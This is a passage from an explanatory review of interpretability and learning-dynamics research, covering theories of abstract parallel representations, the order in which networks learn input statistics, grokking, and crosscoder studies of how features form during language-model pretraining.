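With one hidden layer, this is the square root from before. With four hidden layers, if ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the last hidden layer has ν = 0.04^0.8 = 0.076. From first to last, the four layers have scores of 0.31, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86. Adding layers makes the steps between them smaller, so the last hidden layer gets closer to the targets' score of 0.92 but never passes it.

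The same formula shows that depth can reduce abstraction. If we swap the values so that the inputs have ν_x = 0.04 and the targets have ν_y = 1, a network with one hidden layer still ends at 0.67, but one with four hidden layers now ends at 0.31 because its last layer is closer to targets that are not abstract. Depth therefore increases abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

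### What nonlinear steps do

The units of ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit's sum is s + c, which is 2 for red squares, 0 for red circles and blue squares, and −2 for blue circles. These sums have no interaction component. After the ReLU, the unit's activation is 2 for red squares and 0 for everything else, so the unit is now a red-square detector like those in the lookup table, and its interaction component is as strong as its shape signal.

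Some units are unaffected because their sums depend only on shape or only on colour. For a very wide layer, Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the overall effect from how the nonlinear function changes the similarity between each pair of inputs. If the sums encode only shape and colour, equally strongly, and have a parallelism score of 1, the formula gives a score of 0.47 after the ReLU. The score falls less if the four kinds of picture have a lot in common. For example, it falls to 0.74 if half of the layer's strength is a component that all four share.

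The ReLU and the error function, an S-shaped curve, provably cannot increase a positive parallelism score in such a layer. The same holds for the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of removing them. The result is conjectured to extend to a wider family of functions. It compares a single layer's sums with its activations at one moment, and the next layer's weights can still suppress the interaction again.

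The nonlinearity also affects what the network learns. If the network uses the error function and the sums stay in its nearly linear middle part, the final score is close to the linear prediction. When the targets have no interaction component, a linear network always ends with a score of 1, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer does so only if ν_x is at most 1. With ν_x = 3, the sums end with a score of about 0.12, and the score approaches −1 as ν_x increases further. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative sums by 0.2 raises the limit on ν_x from 1 to 2.25. These results assume that shape and colour are equally strong.

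Alleman and colleagues had already seen this difference in experiments and traced it to how individual units learn. They placed four clusters of inputs at random positions, assigned two clusters to each class, and trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the classes apart. In networks with the tanh function, another S-shaped curve, the hidden layer came to reflect mostly the classes. In ReLU networks, it kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. Probes could decode the trained classes from both kinds of network. For groupings of the clusters that the networks were not trained on, decoding accuracy rose during training in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks.

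During gradient descent, each input pulls a hidden unit's weights towards itself or pushes them away, depending on its class. The strength of this effect is proportional to the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at that input. The ReLU's slope is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for the rest. If a ReLU unit responds to only one of the two clusters in its class, the other has no effect on its weights, and the unit specialises further. Tanh is steepest near zero and flattens at both ends, so a tanh unit that already responds strongly to one cluster is pulled only weakly by that cluster and more strongly by the other. Its responses to the two clusters even out, and the unit comes to represent the class.

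Tanh networks learn more abstract representations than ReLU networks only in some cases. Alleman and colleagues gradually moved the input clusters towards an arrangement in which no straight boundary separates the classes, as when red squares and blue circles form one class and red circles and blue squares the other. In that arrangement, both kinds of network had low parallelism and CCGP. Once the classes were even slightly separable, the tanh networks largely discarded the input geometry, while the ReLU networks did so only gradually. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made the tanh networks switch abruptly to preserving the input geometry, at a noise level that depended on how separable the classes were.

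Yang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU-like functions might work well in language models because nobody can design clean targets for next-token prediction, so it could help if the network relies more on structure in the text. They don't test this.

### Tests in larger networks and in monkeys

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 3dshapes images of red and blue cubes and spheres, with random floor and wall colours, object sizes and orientations. Their convolutional network's score plateaued below 1, which matches the theory. But they had built an interaction into the training targets (ν_y = 0.125), so the targets' own score was only 0.78. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary labels would plateau below 1.

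They also trained small ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. In one test they set the variance of the starting weights to values from 0.03 to 30, with 20 runs at each value. The highest score reached during training fell as the variance rose, as the theory predicts. In another test, with networks of two, four, six and eight blocks, the deeper networks ended with higher scores. Within the eight-block networks, the score also rose from block to block.

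These results are encouraging because ResNets break several of the theory's assumptions, including linearity, but the agreement is only qualitative. The depth comparison used a single set of targets, so it doesn't test the more distinctive prediction that depth lowers the score when the targets are less abstract than the inputs. Deeper layers could be more abstract for many other reasons.

A test of the nonlinearity's effect in a large model used DINOv3, an image model from Meta with 24 blocks. The test replaced the nonlinear function in one block at a time with a function that returns its input unchanged, then measured the score for shape just after that block. The score rose or stayed the same in every block. The proof doesn't cover DINOv3's nonlinearity, the GELU, which is a smoothed version of the ReLU.

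When they did the same to the last block of Gemma 4, the average parallelism score rose from 0.207 to 0.242. For each language concept, they then trained a probe on 40 of the 80 word pairs and tested it on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell for only one of the 18 concepts, French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

Each accuracy was measured on 80 test words, so the drop for French–Spanish is one word and the average gain is less than one word per concept. Most of the concepts pair English with another language, so they also overlap. The parallelism score rose for every concept, and this is better evidence for the theory than the change in accuracy, which is too small to be of much practical use.

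Averaging helps explain why these probes are so accurate despite the low parallelism scores. A score of 0.207 is the average similarity between the directions of two word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre" against "water" and "agua". A probe trained on 40 pairs effectively averages their directions, which cancels much of what is specific to each word. If the differences between paired words were all equally long, the averaged direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.43 with the direction of a new pair, about twice the similarity between individual pairs.

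The last test used macaque recordings that Majaj, Hong and colleagues published in 2015. Area V4 is an intermediate stage of the visual system, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a later one. If the brain resembles a deep network whose targets are more abstract than its inputs, representations in IT should be more abstract than those in V4. Yang and colleagues arranged pictures of animals, tables, fruits and boats in a two-by-two design. Animals and tables have limbs, and animals and fruits are natural.

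The parallelism score was higher in IT than in V4 by 0.676 for limbs and 0.682 for naturalness, even with the same number of recording sites from each area. A probe for limbs trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other had an accuracy of 0.599 in IT and 0.371 in V4. For naturalness, the accuracies were 0.655 and 0.389. The V4 accuracies are below chance, which suggests that the directions there tended to oppose each other, as they do when the interaction is stronger than the signal.

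This is weak evidence for the theory's account of why depth helps, because other theories also predict that later visual areas are more abstract. Yang and colleagues had only two contexts for each concept, and 70 of the 88 V4 sites came from one monkey. The gap was larger in that monkey alone, and in the other monkey it had the same direction but was noisier.

### Other explanations for parallel directions

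Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained feedforward networks with supervised and reinforcement learning and found that learning several tasks at once made the representations abstract. They propose that animals have such representations because they also have to do many things with the same information.

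The law for the end of training helps explain why the choice of tasks matters. Suppose a linear network has to give each of the four kinds of picture its own label, with one output for red squares, one for blue squares and so on. Those targets are a lookup table, so ν_y is 1. With pictures on a black background, ν_x is also 1, and the final score is 0. If the network instead has to answer two separate questions, whether the object is square and whether it is red, ν_y is 0 and the final score is 1. The labels carry the same information in both cases, but only the separate questions reward a shape direction that is the same in both colours.

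In Ito and colleagues' small ReLU networks, practice with pairs of rules raised the parallelism score significantly more than practice with single rules, and combining both kinds of practice did not raise it significantly further. But higher parallelism didn't guarantee good performance. After practice with single rules, networks scored only 31.5% on the full three-rule task before training on it, where chance was 25%. During the combined practice, parallelism and performance on the full task rose together, but this would also happen if practice improved each independently.

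Jiang and colleagues explain this alignment by how gradient descent trains a model to predict the next token. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and many arrangements of its hidden layers could produce the same probabilities. Gradient descent tends to find some of these arrangements rather than others, which is known as implicit bias. Jiang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of language, gradient descent eventually makes a concept's directions exactly parallel across contexts.

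Their proof concerns the limit of infinite training, while Yang and colleagues describe the course of training and allow the score to end below 1. The average score in Gemma 4 is 0.207, far below the proof's limit of 1. This doesn't refute the proof, because Gemma's training was finite and a direction measured from a single pair of words is noisy. But it does mean the implicit bias of gradient descent can't fully explain what we find in trained models.

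These accounts are largely compatible. The theory of Yang and colleagues explains how the tasks affect the representation through the targets, and Alleman and colleagues explain why the choice of nonlinear function determines how much influence the targets have. None of these accounts provides a way to calculate ν_y for the next-token targets of a real language model, which we would need to predict the model's score.

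### What the simplifying assumptions rule out

The formula for the score requires S and I to be at right angles, which means squares and circles must be equally far apart in red and in blue. This excludes the case where nine in ten squares are red and the vector for "square" is shorter among blue pictures. Yang and colleagues also use equal numbers of all four kinds of picture. The theory can therefore explain how a direction becomes parallel across contexts, but not how it becomes independent of how often each context occurred.

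A linear network can only strengthen or weaken modes that its inputs already contain, because a mode absent from the inputs has a growth rate of zero. Concepts such as "French" or "odd number" presumably need nonlinear layers to build them from tokens or pixels, and the linear theory does not describe that step. The theoretical results for nonlinear networks apply to a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, and the results on depth apply to linear networks. Yang and colleagues have experiments but no theory for deep nonlinear networks, which are the kind people use in practice.

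The theory also assumes that the readout is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster than the other weights. In a simulation of a small linear network where both sets of weights learned at the same speed, the score was close to the theory's late in training but differed early on, when the readout was still learning to use the hidden layer. In that simulation, the score peaked under the simplified readout. These results suggest that the assumption is useful for the later part of training but unreliable for the earliest part.

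This matters for the overshoot, which begins early in training. The convolutional network's score also rose and then fell, so the simplified readout is probably not the only cause of such curves. But the height and timing of the peak in a real network could differ considerably from the theory's predictions.

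## Which statistics of the input do networks learn first?

Yang and colleagues' theory describes the data by the average of each kind of picture. Photographs and text contain many other regularities, and networks tend to learn statistics in a particular order, called the distributional simplicity bias. They first use averages, or first-order statistics, such as the typical brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. They then use pairwise correlations, or second-order statistics, which are listed in a table called the covariance. An example is how often two neighbouring pixels are bright together. Networks use higher-order statistics only later. These are relations among three or more pixels, and most shapes depend on them.

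The order in which networks learn input statistics matters for abstraction. If a network recognises ships by the average blue of the sea, its direction for "ship" depends on the colour of the background. That direction can detach from colour only once the network uses something else to recognise ships.

### One neuron, then ten classes of photographs

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed the bias and derived it for a single neuron that sorts points into two classes. While the neuron's weights are small, each training step depends almost entirely on the difference between the two classes' averages, so the weight vector turns towards that difference, which is the concept direction of the raw inputs. As the weights grow, products of two inputs also begin to affect the training steps. The weights then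 turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects the difference between the averages for how the inputs vary together within each class. The next correction that adds information involves products of four inputs, and it brings the neuron closer to the best possible boundary.

The neuron's boundary stays a straight line throughout training, so the neuron doesn't learn a more complex function. Training changes only which statistics determine the line's position.

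Nobody has a similar derivation for deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and imitations of it. For the crudest imitation, they drew random images for each class with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. They made more realistic imitations with two kinds of image generator. They trained copies of a convolutional network, ResNet18, from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and one on each imitation, then tested every copy on real photographs.

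The copy trained on the crudest imitation, which preserved only the averages and covariances of the real photographs, matched the copy trained on the photographs for about 50 training steps. The copies trained on the two generators' images matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They also found it in a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify another set of images, ImageNet. That network's starting weights were neither small nor random, so small random starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

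The experiment doesn't show that networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. No probability distribution has the right third-order statistics and no higher-order ones, so the generators' images are just more realistic overall. Two networks with equal accuracy may also classify different images correctly.

Later work found a similar order in other settings. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) treats an image as a sum of waves and reports that networks first learn to use the strength of each wave, which reflects pairwise correlations between pixels, and then its position, which largely determines where edges fall. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar order in networks that learn to remove noise from images instead of classifying them.

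### Why the loss follows a U

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images and, throughout training, tested them on synthetic images that matched only the low-order statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible.

The networks' loss on the synthetic images fell early in training and then rose. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariance. By the end of training, accuracy on the synthetic images was often below the 10% expected from guessing.

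The loss can fall only if the network uses statistics that the synthetic images contain. A random image with the averages and covariance of ships has no hull or mast, so a network that relies on those shapes will misclassify it. The rise in loss therefore suggests that the network has come to rely on structure the synthetic images lack. The results for handwritten digits fit this explanation, since random images with the digits' averages and covariances are clearly recognisable as digits, and the networks' accuracy on them fell very little.

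The loss could also rise because a mature network handles any strange image badly. Belrose and colleagues addressed this by editing real images to have the low-order statistics of another class. For example, a photograph of a Pekinese dog with the pixel values of goldfish pictures is still recognisably a dog, but its fur is reddish. Early in training, the networks often assigned edited images to the class the statistics came from. When the edits changed both averages and covariances, one type of network did so for over 40% of images after about 1,000 steps. A general failure on strange images wouldn't explain why these errors favoured that class. By the end of training, the networks were less sensitive to such edits.

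### From pixels to word pairs

The average word vector in a text corresponds to the average brightness of images. Suppose a corpus consists of "birds eat fish" twice and "fish eat" twice. A one-hot vector has a 1 in its word's position and 0 elsewhere, so "birds" is (1, 0, 0), "eat" is (0, 1, 0) and "fish" is (0, 0, 1). The average of the ten vectors in the corpus is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which gives the frequency of each word.

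For second-order statistics, we multiply every number in one word's vector by every number in the next word's. For "birds eat", this gives a three-by-three grid with a single 1, in the row for "birds" and the column for "eat". The corpus has six neighbouring pairs within sentences. Averaging their grids gives the table of word pairs, with 1/3 each for "birds eat", "eat fish" and "fish eat", and 0 for everything else. Multiplying three neighbouring vectors in the same way and averaging the results gives the table of triples.

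Belrose and colleagues proved that this correspondence holds for any vocabulary and any order. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, so the first three tables count unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. Under this bias, a language model should first learn how common each word is, then which word tends to follow which, and then longer patterns.

The example also shows how a U-shaped loss curve can arise in language. Text generated from the pair table can contain "fish eat fish", which never occurs in the corpus, because both of its pairs are common. A model that uses only pairs gives this sentence a reasonable probability. Once it learns the triples, it gives the sentence a very low probability, so its loss on such text rises.

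Belrose and colleagues generated text from the unigram and bigram statistics of the corpus used to train Pythia, a family of open language models. They then measured the loss on this text at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss on both kinds of text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. It reached its minimum earlier on the unigram text than on the bigram text.

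After that, the loss fell again, unlike in the image classifiers. Late in training, the largest model's loss was lower towards the end of a generated passage than near its start, so the model seems to have been inferring the passage's statistics as it read. The models had probably not returned to the old statistics. Belrose and colleagues treat this evidence as correlational. They saw no U-shaped loss curve on trigram or four-gram text, although the trigram loss levelled off at about the same point.

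### Early predictions and bigram circuits

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen found that the predictions of four language models approached raw word frequencies early in training and then diverged from them. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how general this pattern is in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using 1,418 model instances and counting each checkpoint separately. Their test words came from sentences that were not in any of the models' training data.

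The language models' predictions correlated most strongly with word frequency early in training, then with bigram probability, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, all showed this pattern. When Michaelov and colleagues trained the three architectures on the same text, the models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with each other from training step 80 onwards.

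Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict each model's output from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Together, these three measures accounted for 86 to 98% of the variance when frequency had its greatest influence. Similarity in meaning began to matter during the same early phase as frequency, so the models became sensitive to topic before they had learned n-grams. This sensitivity still falls short of abstraction, because the similarity measure came from word vectors, which reflect how words occur together.

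Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights that make bigram predictions. They froze a trained model and learned an on-off switch for each weight, aiming to reproduce the bigram table with as few weights on as possible. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, predictions made with only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings correlated at 0.96 with the true bigram values. Keeping more than about 10 million weights improved the match little, whatever the model's size. Most of the chosen weights were in the first layer, which turns a representation of the current token into a rough prediction of the next.

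These circuits form early and remain after the model's output stops resembling a bigram table. In the same Pythia model, the circuit reproduced bigrams most efficiently at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. The best 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at that step and still reached 0.919 at the end of training (step 143,000). So in the rising part of the U, the model's predictions have moved away from a statistic, but the weights that compute it may still be there. This does not establish how much finished models rely on such statistics.

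Chang and Bergen's search can also find bigram circuits in models with random weights, especially with trained embeddings, although these circuits match bigram predictions less closely. Finding a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Removing the circuit is a better test. In trained models, this did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger set of weights selected to reproduce the model's own predictions, and the generated text collapsed into repetitions of one frequent token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

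### Networks that store first and compute later

Some tasks have no useful low-order statistics. In addition modulo 7, numbers wrap around like the hours on a seven-hour clock, so 5 + 4 = 2. In the full table of 49 sums, each value of either number appears with each answer exactly once, so neither number alone helps predict the answer, and a network has to use both.

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of each of a set of arithmetic tables and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training sum right but stayed near chance on the others. After much more training, their accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly perfect. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as a ratio of training times, so a network that learns its training sums at step 1,000 and the unseen ones at step 100,000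 has a delay of 100.

The network behaves like a lookup table at first and uses a rule after the jump. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) credits Nanda and colleagues with finding that the jump coincides with the appearance of a Fourier basis, a set of waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes the same structure as numbers arranged in circles or helices.

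Placing numbers on a circle makes the wrap-around automatic. On a seven-hour clock, 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Adding them gives nine sevenths, which is one full turn plus two sevenths, so the answer is 2. Adding 4 is the same rotation from any starting point, so the rule works for sums the network has never seen.

The parallelism score would miss this kind of abstraction. The representation of "one more" is perfectly regular, but as with the days of the week, each step points in a different direction, and the average cosine between the seven steps is −1/6.

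How long a network stores individual sums before it generalises depends on the setup. A penalty on large weights reliably shortens this delay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) lists, among other explanations, that a memorising subnetwork competes with a generalising one. The penalty could favour the generalising one because a single shared rule needs less weight than many stored sums. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting the architecture to suit modular addition can greatly shorten or eliminate the delay.

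Networks may also never learn the general rule. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.63 million parameters reached about 98% accuracy on sums like those it had trained on, but still had 0% accuracy on a held-out case after 1.5 million steps. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes that grok consistently narrows as the modulus grows.

Grokking can't serve as a general account of how large language models learn. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a large model had memorised most of its data and then began to generalise. The model memorised different data at different times, and its scores on some benchmarks improved well after its loss on related training data had levelled off. This late improvement resembles grokking within particular domains, but it doesn't show whether the model replaced stored examples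 with a rule.

Two differences probably explain why the result from small networks doesn't carry over to language models. Pretraining usually passes over its text about once, whereas the small networks see the same sums thousands of times. Ordinary text also has many useful low-order statistics, so a language model can improve without storing whole examples.

### Is the bias in the network or in the data?

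Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks may simply favour frequent patterns, and that natural data may happen to contain many frequent patterns that low-order statistics describe well. This is hard to rule out for language because shorter n-grams are always at least as frequent as the longer ones that contain them. For example, "birds eat fish" can't occur more often than "birds eat". We would therefore expect the n-gram results from a preference for either simplicity or frequency.

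The agreement between architectures rules out a cause specific to transformers, but it doesn't separate the effects of the task, the data and the training method. Michaelov and colleagues think that next-token prediction itself may be the main cause, but all of their models learned by gradient descent from mostly English text.

The best evidence that the network itself contributes to the order of learning comes from settings where researchers control the data. In the single neuron, averages dominate the first steps because the weights are small, even if higher-order statistics would separate the classes better. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) edited training data so that every class had the same average, or the same average and covariance. Matching the covariance as well sometimes added information about the class to the higher-order statistics. Some networks learned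 to use this information, but only after many passes through the data. Because it was available from the start, the delay suggests that networks are slower to learn higher-order structure even when simpler statistics don't distinguish the classes.

Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that networks generalise well on photographs partly because of how photographs are structured, and that learning may fail on data without such structure. Brightness in a photograph changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and the statistics look much the same at different scales. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe synthetic experiments in which transformers learned to use examples in their context only if the training data came in bursts and included many rare classes. They also report that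 how often a word appears in the corpus is the main predictor of when a language model learns it, and that features for surface statistics form before more abstract ones.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to combine the two explanations. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 1 bit of error per example, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total below 1,000 examples, and the complex rule does above that. The point at which the complex rule becomes the better choice therefore depends on both how simple each rule is and how well it predicts the data.

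In tests on partly synthetic data, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this account predicts. But the account concerns how much data a network has, not how long it has trained, so it explains the order of learning within a single run only by analogy. A more direct test would be to train a network on an artificial language in which a three-word pattern improves predictions as much as any single word or pair does, and see which the network learns first.

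## How do individual features change during pretraining?

The n-gram studies show when a model's predictions change, but each prediction depends on thousands of features. To find out when a model gains a feature for plural nouns, for example, researchers have to follow that feature from checkpoint to checkpoint. This is hard with ordinary sparse autoencoders. If we train a separate one on each checkpoint, the same feature can have a different number in each, so we can't easily tell which feature at step 500 corresponds to which at step 5,000.

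A crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns a single dictionary for several sources of activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to pretraining checkpoints.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

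Take a single token in a single sentence. Each checkpoint computes its own activation vector for that token, x_1 at the first checkpoint, x_2 at the second and so on. The crosscoder has an encoder matrix E_c for each checkpoint c. It multiplies each vector by its matrix, adds up the results with a constant b, and replaces negative totals with zero:

f = ReLU(E_1 x_1 + E_2 x_2 + … + b)

The list f contains one activation per feature, and all the checkpoints share it. A decoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from this list, using a matrix D_c and a constant d_c that belong to that checkpoint:

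x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

Column i of D_c is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint c. Its direction stands for the feature at that point in training, and its length reflects how strongly the feature contributes there. Training minimises the loss

Σ_c |x_c − x̂_c|² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i |D_c,i|

where |D_c,i| is the length of that decoder vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part charges for every active feature at every checkpoint, in proportion to the length of its decoder vector there. Suppose a feature helps to rebuild the activations after step 5,000 but not before. A long vector at the early checkpoints would increase both parts of the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero, and the lengths across checkpoints trace the feature's history. Ge and colleagues used a refined version, with a learned threshold in place of the ReLU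 and a penalty that levels off for large contributions.

For two checkpoints, a feature's relative decoder norm is the length of its decoder vector at the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its lengths at both. A feature with lengths 1 and 3 has a value of 3/4, so it belongs more to the later checkpoint. A value of 0.5 means it belongs equally to both.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two checkpoints if the same inputs activate it. The feature has a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint, and these vectors can point in unrelated directions. To check that a decoder vector's length is a fair measure of the feature's presence, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with decoder vector length, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier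 to read from the activations.

### How much a feature matters at each checkpoint

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting a given task, so Bayazit and colleagues measured each feature's indirect effect, which is how much removing it hurts performance on the task. Their tasks have a right and a wrong next token, and the score is log p(wrong) − log p(right). The indirect effect is the score with the feature set to zero minus the score with the feature intact, so it is positive if the feature was helping.

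Suppose a made-up feature responds to plural nouns for people, and the prompt is "The students", where "are" is right and "is" is wrong. The table shows the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is", with and without the feature. Dividing the ratio with the feature by the ratio without it, then taking the natural logarithm, gives the indirect effect.

| Tokens of training | Ratio with the feature | Ratio without it | Indirect effect | Share of the total |
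|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.25 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4 billion | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 286 billion | 20 | 5 | 1.39 | 0.60 |

The last column is the relative indirect effect, which is the absolute size of each effect divided by the sum of all three absolute sizes, here 2.30. The feature's profile is [0.10, 0.30, 0.60]. We would say the feature matters mainly at the end of training but was already useful at 4 billion tokens.

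Because the ratio uses the absolute sizes of effects, a feature that pushed the model towards "is" early in training and towards "are" later would look like one that helped throughout. A feature with three tiny effects also gets the same profile as one with three large effects in the same proportions. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this second problem by setting average effects below 0.1 to zero.

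Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect from gradients at ten points between its actual value and zero. They checked the estimates by removing the ten most important features individually for each type of agreement problem. The relative indirect effect computed from these estimates had an average rank correlation with the measured damage of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. The gradient estimates are therefore a good guide to which checkpoint depends more on a feature.

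### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters each. They tested the models on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi", and picked checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or in the middle layer's activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, so they used the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and the final one at 286 billion. They used OLMo checkpoints at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and BLOOM checkpoints at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion. Each crosscoder compared two or three checkpoints and learned 16,384 features from the middle layer.

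After 128 million training tokens, Pythia's most important features included one for words ending in "-ese" and one for names ending in "-ara". At 1 billion tokens, they included features for the endings "-ans" and "-ists" and for the single words "man" and "woman". By 4 billion tokens, Pythia had features for compound nouns and for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Some features, such as one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs, like "performance", mattered almost only at the end of training.

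Bayazit and colleagues present this trend as a qualitative finding because it rests on descriptions of a few features. They examined the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Across the three Pythia checkpoints they compared, this gave 24 different features, and the annotators found a linguistic role for 20 of them. The annotators wrote the descriptions without seeing the relative indirect effects, which guards against fitting them to the expected order. But Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are partly subjective, and they report no statistical test of whether later features are more abstract.

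The trend is less clear in OLMo. Its feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, the reverse of what happened in Pythia. Of the seven features specific to the last checkpoint, three responded to line breaks and two had no label. Bayazit and colleagues note that OLMo may keep more surface-level features than Pythia. However, OLMo's last two checkpoints equally share a feature for plural nouns that describe people by their job or attributes.

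Many of the 100 most important features in Pythia were shared between 4 and 286 billion training tokens, when accuracy was about the same. Others, judging by their relative indirect effects, mattered almost entirely at one of those two points. The model therefore seems to keep changing how it solves the task after its accuracy has levelled off.

In BLOOM, many early features responded to only one language. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, while the features shared across languages mostly detected punctuation. One shared feature, for the concept "boss", responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe" and mattered at both 6 and 55 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at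 55 billion tokens and then rose markedly by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of what Hindi shared with the other languages was punctuation.

The feature labels give only weak support for reading the rise at 341 billion tokens as the formation of universal grammatical features. At least seven features specific to the last checkpoint appear in both the English and the French lists. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the annotators found no role for the other five. These five may do something grammatical that is hard to see in example sentences, but we can't count them as evidence of shared grammar until we know what they do.

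### When features form

Ge and colleagues studied features in less linguistic detail but at more points in training. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, including every public checkpoint before step 10,000. The features fell mostly into two groups. Initialization features were already present in the random starting network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others slowly, and peaked at various later times. Most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

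We can compare this with the agreement study by converting tokens to training steps. Pythia's 143,000 steps cover 286 billion tokens, or about 2 million per step, so 1 billion tokens is about step 500 and 4 billion is about step 2,000. Most of the emergent features begin to form between these two checkpoints, which may explain why features for word endings give way to features for broader classes over the same period.

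Ge and colleagues found that the features' directions also changed around step 1,000. For most features, the decoder vector after this step was nearly perpendicular to the one before it, and the vectors then rotated more slowly until the end of pretraining. We could therefore infer little about a concept's direction at step 5,000 from its direction at step 500, even if the same words activate it at both steps.

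Ge and colleagues tested whether features that peak later in training are more complex. They had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, rate 100 randomly chosen emergent features using the ten passages that activated each one most. The scale ran from 1, for a single word, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with peak time (p = 0.002). The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but peak time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings. Complexity also differs from abstraction, since a feature for a narrow kind of scientific passage might be rated higher than one for all plural nouns.

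They also sorted features in the larger model with fixed rules. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular word, mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features respond when a token appears again in a passage, and help the model predict whatever followed it the first time. They mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that respond throughout a specific kind of context. This order makes sense because earlier work found that the induction mechanism relies on components that look at the previous token.

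A similar order appeared within a single task. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to ignore "desk" when choosing the verb. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it.

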